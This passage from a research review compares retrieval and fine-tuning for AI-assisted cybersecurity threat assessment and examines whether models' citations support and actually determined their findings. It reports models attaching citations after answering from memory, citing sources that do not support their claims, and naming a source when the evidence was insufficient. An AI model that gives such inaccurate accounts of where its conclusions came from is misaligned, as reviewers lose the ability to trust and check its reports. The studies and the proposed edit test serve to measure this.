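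Finding the right page didn't stop the model from over-reporting either. For example, a group called MuddyWater used two tools to steal stored passwords. All three retrieved pages pointed to credential access, the correct tactic, but GPT-3.5 also listed defence evasion, discovery and lateral movement.

The table can't show whether retrieval beats fine-tuning, because the two methods were tested on different models. SecureBERT is far smaller than GPT-3.5, which scored 0.06 higher even without retrieval. Retrieval then raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.60 to 0.68. SecureBERT was also trained on general descriptions with no labelled attacks, whereas an organisation would normally fine-tune on its past cases. Fayyazi and colleagues chose this training to test whether the model could interpret unfamiliar attacks. They didn't fine-tune GPT-3.5 because of the computing it would require, so the table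 lacks the most useful comparison, which is between retrieval and fine-tuning on the same model.

### The retriever matters more than the label "RAG"

In a later study, *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025) kept the model fixed and changed only the retrieval. They tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, on 466 true-or-false statements about known software vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability has a public identifier called a CVE number.

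| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No records | 59.2% |
| Records chosen by similarity of meaning | 57.6% |
| Records chosen by meaning and keywords | 62.5% |
| The same, with priority for matching CVE numbers | 72.7% |
| Records prepared by hand | 82.8% |

Without records, the model answered "false" every time, so its 59.2% accuracy is just the share of statements that were false. Basic retrieval did slightly worse. With good records, the same model gained more than 20 percentage points, so a test that reports only whether "RAG" helped or failed omits the most important detail, the quality of the retrieved records.

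The 72.7% figure, though, is a poor guide to threat assessment. Matching by CVE number works because the question contains the number. In the single sign-on scenario, the retriever has no code to match, because the code, V7, is the answer. The 62.5% figure is a closer comparison, and it is only about three points better than always answering "false".

The model may also answer incorrectly even when the retriever finds a good record. One statement claimed that a flaw affected Mozilla Firefox on iPhones. The first record the retriever found named a different Mozilla browser, Focus, so the statement was false. Borah and colleagues list this among the questions the model repeatedly got wrong. A person reading quickly might also confuse the two similar product names.

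Retrieval helped less where the model probably already knew the material. On 103 multiple-choice questions about common types of software weakness, Llama-3-8B scored 85.4% without retrieval and 92.2% with the combined search. An unpublished standard such as the Italian one should leave more room for improvement.

### Real incident reports

Real reports are harder to classify than ATT&CK's own descriptions, which are short and tidy. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) collected 2,076 sentences from 83 reports on real intrusions. They labelled the sentences using a list of 211 techniques. A sentence could have several labels, and 795 had none.

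Seven open models were tested without retrieval, in 53 combinations of model and settings. DeepSeek-V2.5, a 2024 model, had the best F1, at 0.22. Llama-3.1-70B, also from 2024, reached 0.32 when given the five most relevant technique definitions for each sentence.

Ryan and colleagues caution that they can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two scores come from models of different sizes with different prompts. Comparing Llama-3.1-70B with and without retrieval removes the difference in size. Its best F1 without retrieval was 0.21, about 0.11 lower than with it. In one of the runs that scored 0.21, precision was 0.19 and recall 0.24, compared with 0.27 and 0.41 with retrieval. The prompts still differed, because the runs that scored 0.21 asked the model to reason step by step and the retrieval run didn't. But in another comparison, step-by-step reasoning raised this model's score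 from 0.16 to 0.21, so its absence can't easily explain the gain with retrieval. This is the clearest evidence here that retrieval improves the choice of ATT&CK entries, and it comes from realistic text.

One error suggests why definitions help. A report described an attacker who "staged a ransomware binary" on each machine. The right technique was Ingress Tool Transfer, which covers bringing tools into a network. Gemma 3, working without retrieval, chose Data Staged, which covers data that an attacker gathers before stealing it. The model had apparently matched the word "staged", and a definition in the prompt could have prevented the error. However, a retriever that relied on similar wording might also fetch Data Staged.

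Even with retrieval, nearly three-quarters of the techniques the model reported were wrong. Errors in the ground truth may explain some of this, since the two annotators' agreement averaged only 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model's choices were still much too unreliable to use without review.

Larger models also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between size and F1. This is another reason not to read the gap between SecureBERT and GPT-3.5 as a difference between methods.

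Better retrieval may raise these scores further. *Hierarchical Retrieval Augmented Generation for Adversarial Technique Annotation in Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a retriever that uses the links between tactics and techniques. Ryan and colleagues credit it with a 3.8% gain in F1 over ordinary retrieval. Other designs, such as *MEvince* (2026), use knowledge to constrain the model's reasoning.

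### Fine-tuning on analysts' work

The most realistic test of fine-tuning is *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by a team of mostly Microsoft researchers and security staff. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on Microsoft's internal security data, including examples of question answering, mapping threat reports to standard categories, and turning plain language into database queries. They then tested the model on the steps an analyst follows, from sorting incoming articles to drafting a report.

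| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Priority score matches the analysts' | 57% | 60% |
| Useful new sources found per case | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| Technical traces of an attack, precision | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| ATT&CK techniques, precision | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ATT&CK techniques, recall | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of threat-actor profile (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.7 (doubtful) |
| Accuracy of root-cause account (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.4 |

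Fine-tuning made the model worse at choosing ATT&CK techniques, even though the training mixture included mapping tasks that were presumably similar. Precision and recall both fell, lowering F1 from about 0.25 to 0.21.

The drop in useful sources is much larger. In this step, the model started from one article about an incident and searched the web for pages that added something new. The original model processed 6.22 pages per case, and 57% of them were useful. The fine-tuned model processed 1.75, and 22% were useful. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model searched in a more focused way, possibly because it already knew more about the incidents, but a more focused search should have raised the share of useful pages. An organisation that wants a fine-tuned model to look things up should test whether it still does so properly.

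Fine-tuning's greatest apparent success is on threat-actor profiles, but the reported scores may be unreliable. A profile describes who was behind an attack and how they usually operate. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, graded each profile on six qualities, such as relevance and clarity. The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored far above the original on all six. However, its scores are all within 0.001 of those for o3-mini, a different OpenAI model that was not fine-tuned for the study. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match that closely across 412 articles. Their scores also match exactly on all six qualities in a second set of results, where both models ran inside a larger system.

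The most likely explanation is that someone copied one model's results into the other's column. Readers can't tell from the published numbers which column is right, so the improvement in profiles shouldn't count as evidence until Chen and colleagues correct or explain the numbers. Another sign of careless reporting is that they write that the larger system improved precision on technical traces by 26 percentage points, while their results list gains of about 2 to 5.

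The accounts of root causes, which explain how an attack succeeded, don't have this problem. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy score from 3.5 to 4.4 and improved the other five qualities too. Experts complained that untuned models gave correct but sparse answers, and training examples can teach a model how much detail analysts expect.

The gain in priority scores is too small to mean much. The published recall and precision figures imply that only 99 of the 488 articles belonged in the analysts' queue. If the researchers scored priorities on those 99, the gain is three or four articles.

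The larger system in this study, the Threat Research Agent, offers a rough comparison with retrieval. It searches the web and internal databases, checks technical details against outside sources, and uses feedback from experts. With it, the original GPT-4o's precision on ATT&CK techniques rose from 0.28 to 0.31 and its recall fell from 0.23 to 0.22, so F1 stayed at about 0.25. The agent therefore made little difference on this task, though it did less harm than fine-tuning. It combines too many parts to isolate the effect of retrieval.

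### Training on security text in general

Some organisations may hope to skip their own fine-tuning by choosing a model that someone else has trained on security documents. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested this idea with STRIDE, a widely used method for sorting threats into six categories:

- spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else
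- tampering: changing data without permission
- repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove it
- information disclosure: exposing data to the wrong people
- denial of service: making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege: gaining rights one shouldn't have

This task is closer to a threat assessment than labelling past attacks is, because the model has to work out what a threat could do to a system. The researchers tested eight small models on six threats to 5G mobile networks. Four of the models had been trained further on telecommunications or security text. The researchers multiplied each F1 score by the share of usable answers, so blank or contradictory output lowered a model's score.

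The specialised models weren't consistently better than the general-purpose ones. The highest score, 68.75%, came from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B when it always chose the most probable next token. Under the same setting, the best score for Foundation-Sec-8B, a version of that model with extra security training, was 62.86%. When the researchers allowed some randomness and combined ten runs, both models' best score was 64.71%.

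With only six threats, these differences are tiny. Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer is "yes" for 14 of them. In their best runs without randomness, Llama and Foundation-Sec both found 11 of the 14. Llama raised seven false alarms and Foundation-Sec raised ten, so the gap between them is three false alarms. A program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 56%, and in runs without randomness, only three of the 26 combinations of model and prompt beat that.

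Four worked examples in the prompt made more difference than the specialised training. They added about 9 to 17 points on average for the groups of models with three or eight billion parameters, but didn't help the group of smallest models. The examples showed the models how broadly to apply each category, which general security documents may not explain. Pourhanifeh and colleagues didn't test retrieval or train any model on STRIDE itself, so the study is evidence against relying on general security training but doesn't show how well fine-tuning on past assessments would work.

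### What does fine-tuning teach?

Fine-tuning can do much better when the training matches the task. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 32,000 examples of 16 security tasks. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, a program checked them against the correct identifier, and training made the better ones more probable, so the method didn't rely mainly on copying expert answers. If none of the eight was fully right, a slowly updated copy of the model received the correct answer and wrote a short explanation leading to it. The model then trained on the explanations that passed a quality check.

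The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% on identifying ATT&CK techniques, Foundation-Sec scored 39.2% and the Minerva model scored 48.4%. Model size can't explain this large gain because the base model is the same. However, a model wrote the test scenarios from technique descriptions, and they are probably easier than the sentences in real reports. Alam and colleagues also chose their final version partly by its score on questions that reappear in the test, which may slightly inflate its result. They didn't compare the Minerva model with retrieval.

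Llama-3.1-8B improved by an average of 24.6 percentage points on the four kinds of task that Alam and colleagues had trained it on directly, and by 5.1 points on eight other kinds.

The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone, which is closer to what most organisations would do. That version scored 58.6 on new questions from the same collection as its training data, but only 38.7 on a separate set of security questions. The full method scored about 63 on both. An organisation that tests a fine-tuned model only on cases from its own archive, as in the Italian study, could therefore overestimate how well the model performs.

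Some of the improvement came from better-formatted answers. Two of the base models, both from the Qwen3 family, hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. They improved by 16.8 and 25.9 points on the untrained tasks, much more than Llama did. Alam and colleagues scored any answer their software couldn't parse as empty, so a model could gain many points by learning to put its answer in the right place.

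Fine-tuning can also teach a decision threshold, meaning how much evidence a model needs before it reports a finding. Training examples convey this threshold even if nobody writes it down, because they show which doubtful cases the experts accepted. This could explain why fine-tuning worked so well in the Italian pilot, which didn't ask the model to name any entries. The STRIDE examples may also have conveyed a threshold, through the prompt.

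The results are different for recalling facts. In *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale*, Iyer (2026) fine-tuned a very small model (0.9 billion parameters) on a dictionary of ATT&CK identifiers and their names. The model then correctly named 98.5% of the identifiers in the dictionary but none of the 50 that Iyer had held back from training, and its general ability fell.

The zero is less serious than it looks, because an identifier such as T1105 is an arbitrary label and nobody could work out its name without having seen it. The result shows that fine-tuning can store facts, at least when the training data covers each one directly. That might be enough to get the codes right for a fixed table of a few dozen threats. But training on past assessments covers only the entries that experts used. If nobody had ever assigned a particular vulnerability, the model would have no example of its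 code, while a retriever could still find the entry.

Iyer's model also had almost no knowledge of the attacker groups, software, campaigns and vulnerabilities left out of its training, so learning the dictionary hadn't given it wider knowledge of the subject. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own table should therefore check that the training covers every entry and test whether the model can apply the entries to real systems, which is much harder than naming them.

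## Do the cited sources support what the model says?

The accuracy scores in these tests ignore citations, so a model could pick the right ATT&CK technique, cite a passage about a different one, and lose no points. But citations are much of what RAG offers a reviewer, and they are useful only if the cited passage supports the model's statement. Even a perfect citation doesn't show whether the passage determined the model's judgement.

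Researchers have tested whether citations support a model's claims mostly in general question answering, law and medicine, and they have found citations that don't in all three. Security researchers have done little of this testing.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures as part of ALCE, a benchmark that scores a model's citations automatically. ALCE splits an answer into statements, normally one per sentence, and lists the passages each statement cites.

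Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. For an answer with $n$ statements,

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1\}$$

Here $C_i$ is the text formed by joining the passages cited for statement $s_i$, and $\phi$ is 1 if that text entails the statement and 0 if it doesn't. A statement with no citation scores 0 even if it is true.

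Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

If a finding needs both the entry for M4 and the entry for V7, both are relevant, because removing either one leaves the finding without full support. A citation also scores 0 if its statement isn't fully supported.

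Take an invented assessment with ten statements and twelve citations:

| | Statements | Citations | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Cited, but not fully supported | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No citation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 9 |

Citation recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and citation precision is 9/12, or 0.75. A reviewer would have to find another basis for four of the ten statements. The three citations scored as not supporting their statements may still be worth reading, because one of them might support half of its statement, and partial support is scored as none.

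Despite their names, these metrics don't measure how many real threats the model found. A model that reports only one of ten real threats but cites it perfectly has a citation recall of 1.

For threat assessments, the formula also has to change so that the checker reads the scenario together with the cited entries. No entry in the Italian standard mentions the single sign-on application, so the entry for V7 alone can't entail that this application has V7. A checker that read only the cited entries would reject nearly every finding.

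*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, uses a finer set of measures for models that quote their sources word for word. One is the share of statements that have a citation, and another is the share of quotations that are genuine. A third is the share of genuinely quoted statements that the quotation supports, either fully or at least in part. A model that quoted rarely but well would score highly on the third, so an organisation should look at all of them. The method suits a fixed table of short entries, because software can compare a quotation with the entry without a language model.

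In the 2023 ALCE results, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 51% and GPT-4 had 44% on open-ended questions from an internet forum, when given five retrieved passages. Current models would probably do better.

Another test by Gao and colleagues is more relevant to the choice between RAG and fine-tuning. ChatGPT answered factual questions without any passages, and software then attached the closest passage to each statement. Correctness was almost the same as with ordinary retrieval (38% compared with 40%), but citation recall fell from 74% to 27%. Many of the answers were correct but didn't resemble any passage closely enough to match.

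An organisation that fine-tuned a model and added citations afterwards could have the same problem. Its one advantage would be that when the model names an entry, such as "V7", software can attach the right text every time. The entry might still not support the rest of the sentence.

### Error rates in law and medicine

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools that use RAG. They registered 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones the tools were known to get wrong, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or left key claims uncited.

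| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched the lowest hallucination rate only because it gave so many incomplete answers. Nearly half of its other answers were hallucinated. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

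These rates combine false statements with bad citations, so they don't measure only whether the sources support the claims. They also describe products from the spring of 2024. But they show that a large, professionally maintained library doesn't prevent these errors.

A newer legal study, *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on the instructions. The researchers gave six systems the same model, the same retrieved passages and the same instruction to cite them, then tested each on 185 questions. They scored each answer twice. The lenient score required only the right conclusion. The strict score also required at least one citation, and every citation had to lead to a passage the retriever had returned.

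| System | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% |
| Better retrieval | 60.5% | 43.2% |
| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4% | 21.6% |
| Self-correcting agent | 51.4% | 21.6% |
| Fixed answer structure with self-check | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% |

The last two systems had to state a conclusion, give the rule, explain it, apply it and then restate the conclusion. This fixed order nearly closed the gap between the two scores. Improving the retriever didn't, and the two agent systems, which called the model more often, did much worse.

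Some of the points were lost to badly formatted citations that a reader might still have understood. But the strict score requires only that the cited passage was among those retrieved, so a citation to the wrong passage can pass. Even 70.8% may therefore overstate how often the cited sources support what the model says.

Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to test whether cited sources support the statements in a model's medical answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, reports that valid links didn't guarantee fully supported answers, even for models with retrieval. It separates three things a reader needs to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision at hand. An ordinary list of citations often shows only that the sources exist.

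### What security researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have published the share of findings in threat assessments that are supported by the entries they cite. *Beyond Words* praised the traceability of RAG but didn't check the cited sources.

Later security papers mostly measure things other than whether cited sources support the answers. Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2026), in *MITRE-SAGE*, argue that verifiable evidence in answers could help restore practitioners' trust. Their benchmark has 3,000 questions, largely on MITRE's catalogues and a public vulnerability database. They score multiple-choice answers for accuracy and written ones for relevance, correctness and similarity to a reference answer. Their scoring software, RAGAS, also has a measure of support, but they didn't report it.

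*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal, 2026) reviews systems that analyse threat reports or write detection rules. Its summary of what those systems measure includes accuracy, rule validity and success against emulated attacks, but not citation support.

Some designers have built citations into their systems. In *Minos* (2026), which traces attacks backwards through system logs, the model must label each claim as coming from a threat report, from MITRE or from its own knowledge. The system flags as suspect any claim it can't match. Labelling the model's own knowledge is useful, but a reviewer who sees only "MITRE" can't tell which of several hundred techniques to look up.

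*LLM-powered threat intelligence* (Alhuzali, 2025) comes closest to measuring support. Alhuzali built a RAG system over ATT&CK and used RAGAS to test it on 339 questions. The RAGAS "faithfulness" score, which this report calls support, is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved passages support. The model listed as GPT-4o in the results (and as GPT-4o mini in the methods) scored 0.15 on one set of questions and 0.07 on the other two.

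Those numbers are probably too low, so they are less alarming than they look. In Alhuzali's worked example, the question contained a report on an Iranian group that had attacked Israeli organisations with four custom downloaders, and the model had to name the group. The retriever returned three fragments of bibliographies, listing the titles and dates of articles about several groups.

GPT-4o correctly answered APT34, also known as OilRig, and described the downloaders. Its support score was 0.19, but much of the description came from the report in the question, which the score doesn't count as a source. Leaving the scenario out of the formula causes the same problem. BART, an older model that mostly copied the bibliographies, scored 0.78. All four models scored 0 for factual correctness, although GPT-4o had given both of the group's names.

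In the example, the retrieved sources don't support the model's answer. Their titles link APT34 to Iran and the Middle East but don't mention these downloaders. A reviewer who opened the passages would find nothing connecting the group to this attack. The answer probably came from the model's training.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of a related problem in digital forensics. Two language models read the logs of AI agents that had worked in a simulated bank and cited their inputs by short labels such as "in-3". The models had to work out which records the labels referred to. In 28 cases, the researchers left out the table needed to link labels to records, so the right response was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet, one of the two models, still named a source in 26 of these cases, and 22 of those answers matched the full record.

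An ordinary accuracy test would have given Sonnet credit for all 22. When the researchers supplied the table, both readers gave more answers supported by the evidence. A RAG system's log should therefore store the link between each citation and the exact text of the entry. Otherwise a later reviewer, human or machine, may replace the missing link with a good guess.

### How each failure looks to a reviewer

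An invented source is the easiest failure to catch, at least with a fixed knowledge base. If an assessment cites V43 and the standard has no V43, a program can reject it by checking the list. An organisation with its own table therefore has no reason to accept invented sources from either RAG or fine-tuning. They are much harder to catch when a model cites the open literature. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 331,809 references that language models had produced and found 50.29% of them invalid. A manual check of 400 rejected references found eight that the models hadn't made up, so the true share is probably closer to 49%.

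A real source that doesn't say what the model claims is harder to spot than an invented one, because the link works and the title often looks right. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. U.S.*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, with an opinion by a different judge. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, since the reader has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim. A similar error in the single sign-on assessment would be citing V8, which covers access control, to support a claim about the lack of testing.

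People misreport sources too. Qian and colleagues give the hallucination rate of commercial legal tools as 17% to 43%. They apparently took this range from Magesh and colleagues, who reported 17% to 33%.

Sometimes the source supports only part of the claim. One of GANDR's answers stated that either party could end a contract for material breach, but the clause it cited mentioned breach and not "either party". Citing only V7 for the finding "M4 through V7" has the same defect, and a reviewer who skims may see the familiar words about untested software and stop checking.

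An expert may be more likely than a novice to miss a wrong citation on a correct claim, because the expert recognises the claim as true and has little reason to open the source. The assessment may then be right, but the next person to check it cannot confirm it from the record. It is also possible for only the link to be wrong. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about a urological disease, two reviewers checked every citation and had a separate category for links that led to the wrong source when that source still contained the information.

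The hardest failure to detect is a relevant entry that the retriever never returned. Suppose the retriever returns only V7 and V8, as in the earlier example with $k = 2$. The model reports untested software and weak access control, cites both entries accurately, and omits M4. Citation recall and citation precision are both 1 despite the omission, because recall covers only the statements the model wrote and precision covers only the passages it cited. Checking the citations therefore cannot reveal that M4 is missing.

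Retrievers often miss relevant material. Fayyazi and colleagues' retriever missed the right page in 57% of cases. On Alhuzali's three sets of questions, the retrieved passages covered 34% to 47% of the information in the reference answers. A fine-tuned model can also omit an entry without leaving a record of the omission, for instance because no past assessment used that entry.

To catch an omission, the reviewer has to search the knowledge base independently. If the table is short, the software could instead ask the model about every entry and record a yes or no for each. M4's omission would then appear as a "no" that someone could dispute, though a "no" is hard to support with a citation. The GANDR answer that cited the breach clause also included the claim that the contract didn't address intellectual property, with a citation to a clause on revenue sharing. That clause didn't support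 the claim, and no single clause could have, because the claim was about the whole contract.

### Automatic checkers

Checking every citation by hand is slow, so researchers use a second model to test whether each passage supports its statement. The ALCE study used a model trained to detect when one text entails another. Its results matched human judgments 85% of the time on whether a statement had full support and 78% of the time on whether a citation was relevant. Some of the disagreement arose because the model couldn't detect partial support. Human graders also disagree with each other sometimes. In the study of legal research tools, a second grader matched the first on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

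GANDR's checker reads the question, the retrieved passages and the finished answer, but not the reasoning of the model that wrote it. Two annotators with legal training judged 148 of the statements it had checked, without seeing its verdicts. The checker flagged 88% of the statements they considered poorly supported, and 80% of its warnings were right. At those rates, in a batch of assessments with 25 poorly supported statements, it would flag 22, miss three and raise five or six false alarms. It was much less reliable at telling partly supported, unsupported and miscited statements apart, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on its labels for the type of failure.

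*LLMpedia* (2026) reports higher agreement between the human expert and the model, 88% to 94%, on whether evidence supported a claim or was insufficient. However, the expert was asked whether the model's verdict was right instead of judging the evidence independently, which probably raised agreement. They disagreed most often about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it.

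A more expensive checker may not be better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources and found no statistically significant difference between any of them on factual support. However, six language models drafted the answer key, and a human reviewer then corrected errors and settled disagreements. If all six made the same mistake and the reviewer missed it, a checker that also made it would be marked correct.

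Automatic citation checkers become less trustworthy when a system uses them to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On factual questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but the human score rose by only 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3. About half of the apparent gain came from selecting answers that the checker overrated.

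When Qian and colleagues let the checker decide whether an answer was good enough and set a demanding threshold, it sent almost every answer back for rewriting. The rewrites got worse, and strict accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. Their final design records the checker's verdicts beside each answer without holding the answer back, so a reviewer can start with the statements that the checker flagged.

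## Did the cited source determine the judgement?

A citation checker compares a passage with a statement, so its result is the same whether or not the model used the passage. In the single sign-on case, a model may use V7 only as a label for a weakness it knows from general training. That model might have reported the weakness even if the standard had defined V7 more narrowly. Its assessment would then match the standard only because the standard happens to agree with general opinion.

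### Citations attached after the answer

A model can answer from its weights and then find a passage that seems to match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document says the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that can already answer from its training may cite the first document without using it, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. It may also cite the second document because the word "Berlin" appears there. A reader can see that the second document doesn't support the answer, but can't tell whether the model used the first.

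Wallat and colleagues count citations added after an answer is written as unfaithful by design, since a source found later can't have affected the answer. The same applies to a fine-tuned model if it produces codes that separate software then links to the standard.

To test a system that cites as it writes, the researchers used Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages each. The researchers then took a short statement for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. The added words did not make that passage more relevant to the question. When the original statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously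 uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which goes too far. The 57% is how often a planted decoy worked. Ordinary prompts contain none, so the share of unfaithful citations in normal use could be much lower or higher.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

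Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked: they measured how often the model cited the passage without the planted words. When the model had already cited a passage elsewhere in its answer, a loose count that accepted any citation found that it cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them. The high rate with planted words was therefore no evidence of post-rationalization. The model never cited the retrieved passages it had left uncited unless the words were planted. With the planted words, it cited them for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a fourth set based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one in seven, but pooling the three sets gives about one in eight.

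They concede that these results can be read another way. After the planting, the passage does contain the claim's words, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the model's weights. The answer might have come from the Ledger article both times, with the model placing the citation by crude word matching. Either way, the citation is a poor record of where the answer came from.

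In a coded table, the same crude matching would usually produce correct citations. Only one entry is headed V7, so a model that had already selected V7 could cite the right entry without using its text. An organisation could therefore have nearly perfect citation precision and still not know whether its standard affects the judgements.

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None had a detectably lower rate than the original, and one was 3 points worse on the web-text questions. The study could detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

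### When the knowledge base contradicts the weights

If a model would have given the same answer without a passage, the answer alone can't show whether the passage determined it. Researchers can test this by using a passage that contradicts the answer the model gives without it. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 factual questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. They asked six models each question without a document, then with a correct document, and then with versions of the document in which they had altered the answer.

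| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

For general question answering, a low figure in the middle column is good, because it means the model resisted an error. An organisation with a fixed standard may want a high figure instead. If its standard defines a vulnerability in an unusual way, the model should use that definition even where most online sources use another. By that measure, Claude Opus did worst of the six models, although it had the best overall accuracy in the test. All six date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may behave differently.

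Whether a model followed the document also depended on how much the document's figure had been altered. Asked without a document for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It gave the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed the document less when they had been confident in their own answer. In the steepest case, the chance of following the document fell by 4.5 points for each 10-point rise in confidence.

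GPT-4 followed the supplied text more often when it was strictly told to use only that text than when it was invited to use its own judgement. Adding four more documents to the prompt reduced how often GPT-4o followed the wrong document from 58% to 38%. The prompt for a threat assessment normally contains several entries, so a single-document test may overestimate how closely the model follows any one of them.

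These conflicts are likely to be more of a problem with ATT&CK than with the Italian standard. A model that wasn't trained on the standard won't have learned a competing definition of "V7", though its training may still strongly influence how it judges untested software. Its training data probably included a lot about ATT&CK, including definitions that MITRE has since revised. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), an overview of research on this problem, reports that supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact in question changes over time or is disputed.

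It isn't yet easy to tell from a model's internals whether the cited source determined the judgement. Researchers have found components that seem to rely more on either the prompt or the weights, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that these components can switch roles when the degree of conflict between prompt and weights changes slightly. For now, the practical option is to change the knowledge base and see whether the judgement changes.

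### The edit test

Wallat and colleagues give a condition that any faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either make a different statement or get there by another route, such as different evidence or its own memory. Their experiment tested a different condition, but this one is easy to turn into a test of a threat assessment:

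1. Run the assessment and save the prompt, the retrieved entries in their original order, and the judgement.
2. Rewrite the entry for V7 so that the correct judgement changes. The new text might limit V7 to software bought from an outside supplier. An in-house team built the log-in application, so V7 would no longer apply.
3. Put the edited entry into the saved prompt and rerun the model without running the retriever again. The retriever might rank the edited entry lower and leave it out, which would mix up two different effects.
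4. Record whether the model drops V7, as the new text requires.
5. Restore V7, make an edit of similar length to an unrelated entry in the same prompt, and rerun. The judgement should stay the same.

The last step, the control, is needed because random token choices and small prompt changes can alter a judgement for reasons unrelated to the standard.

The edits should be plausible, because a model might reject an absurd definition, as GPT-4o rejected 300 mg of olanzapine, and still follow the real standard faithfully. A simple program should compare the codes before and after each edit, because a second language model might judge the result by its own knowledge instead of the edited entry. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this type of failure in models that grade answers.

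Suppose an organisation runs the test on 100 past judgements, with these invented results:

| | Judgement changed | Judgement stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant entry edited | 80 | 20 |
| Unrelated entry edited | 5 | 95 |

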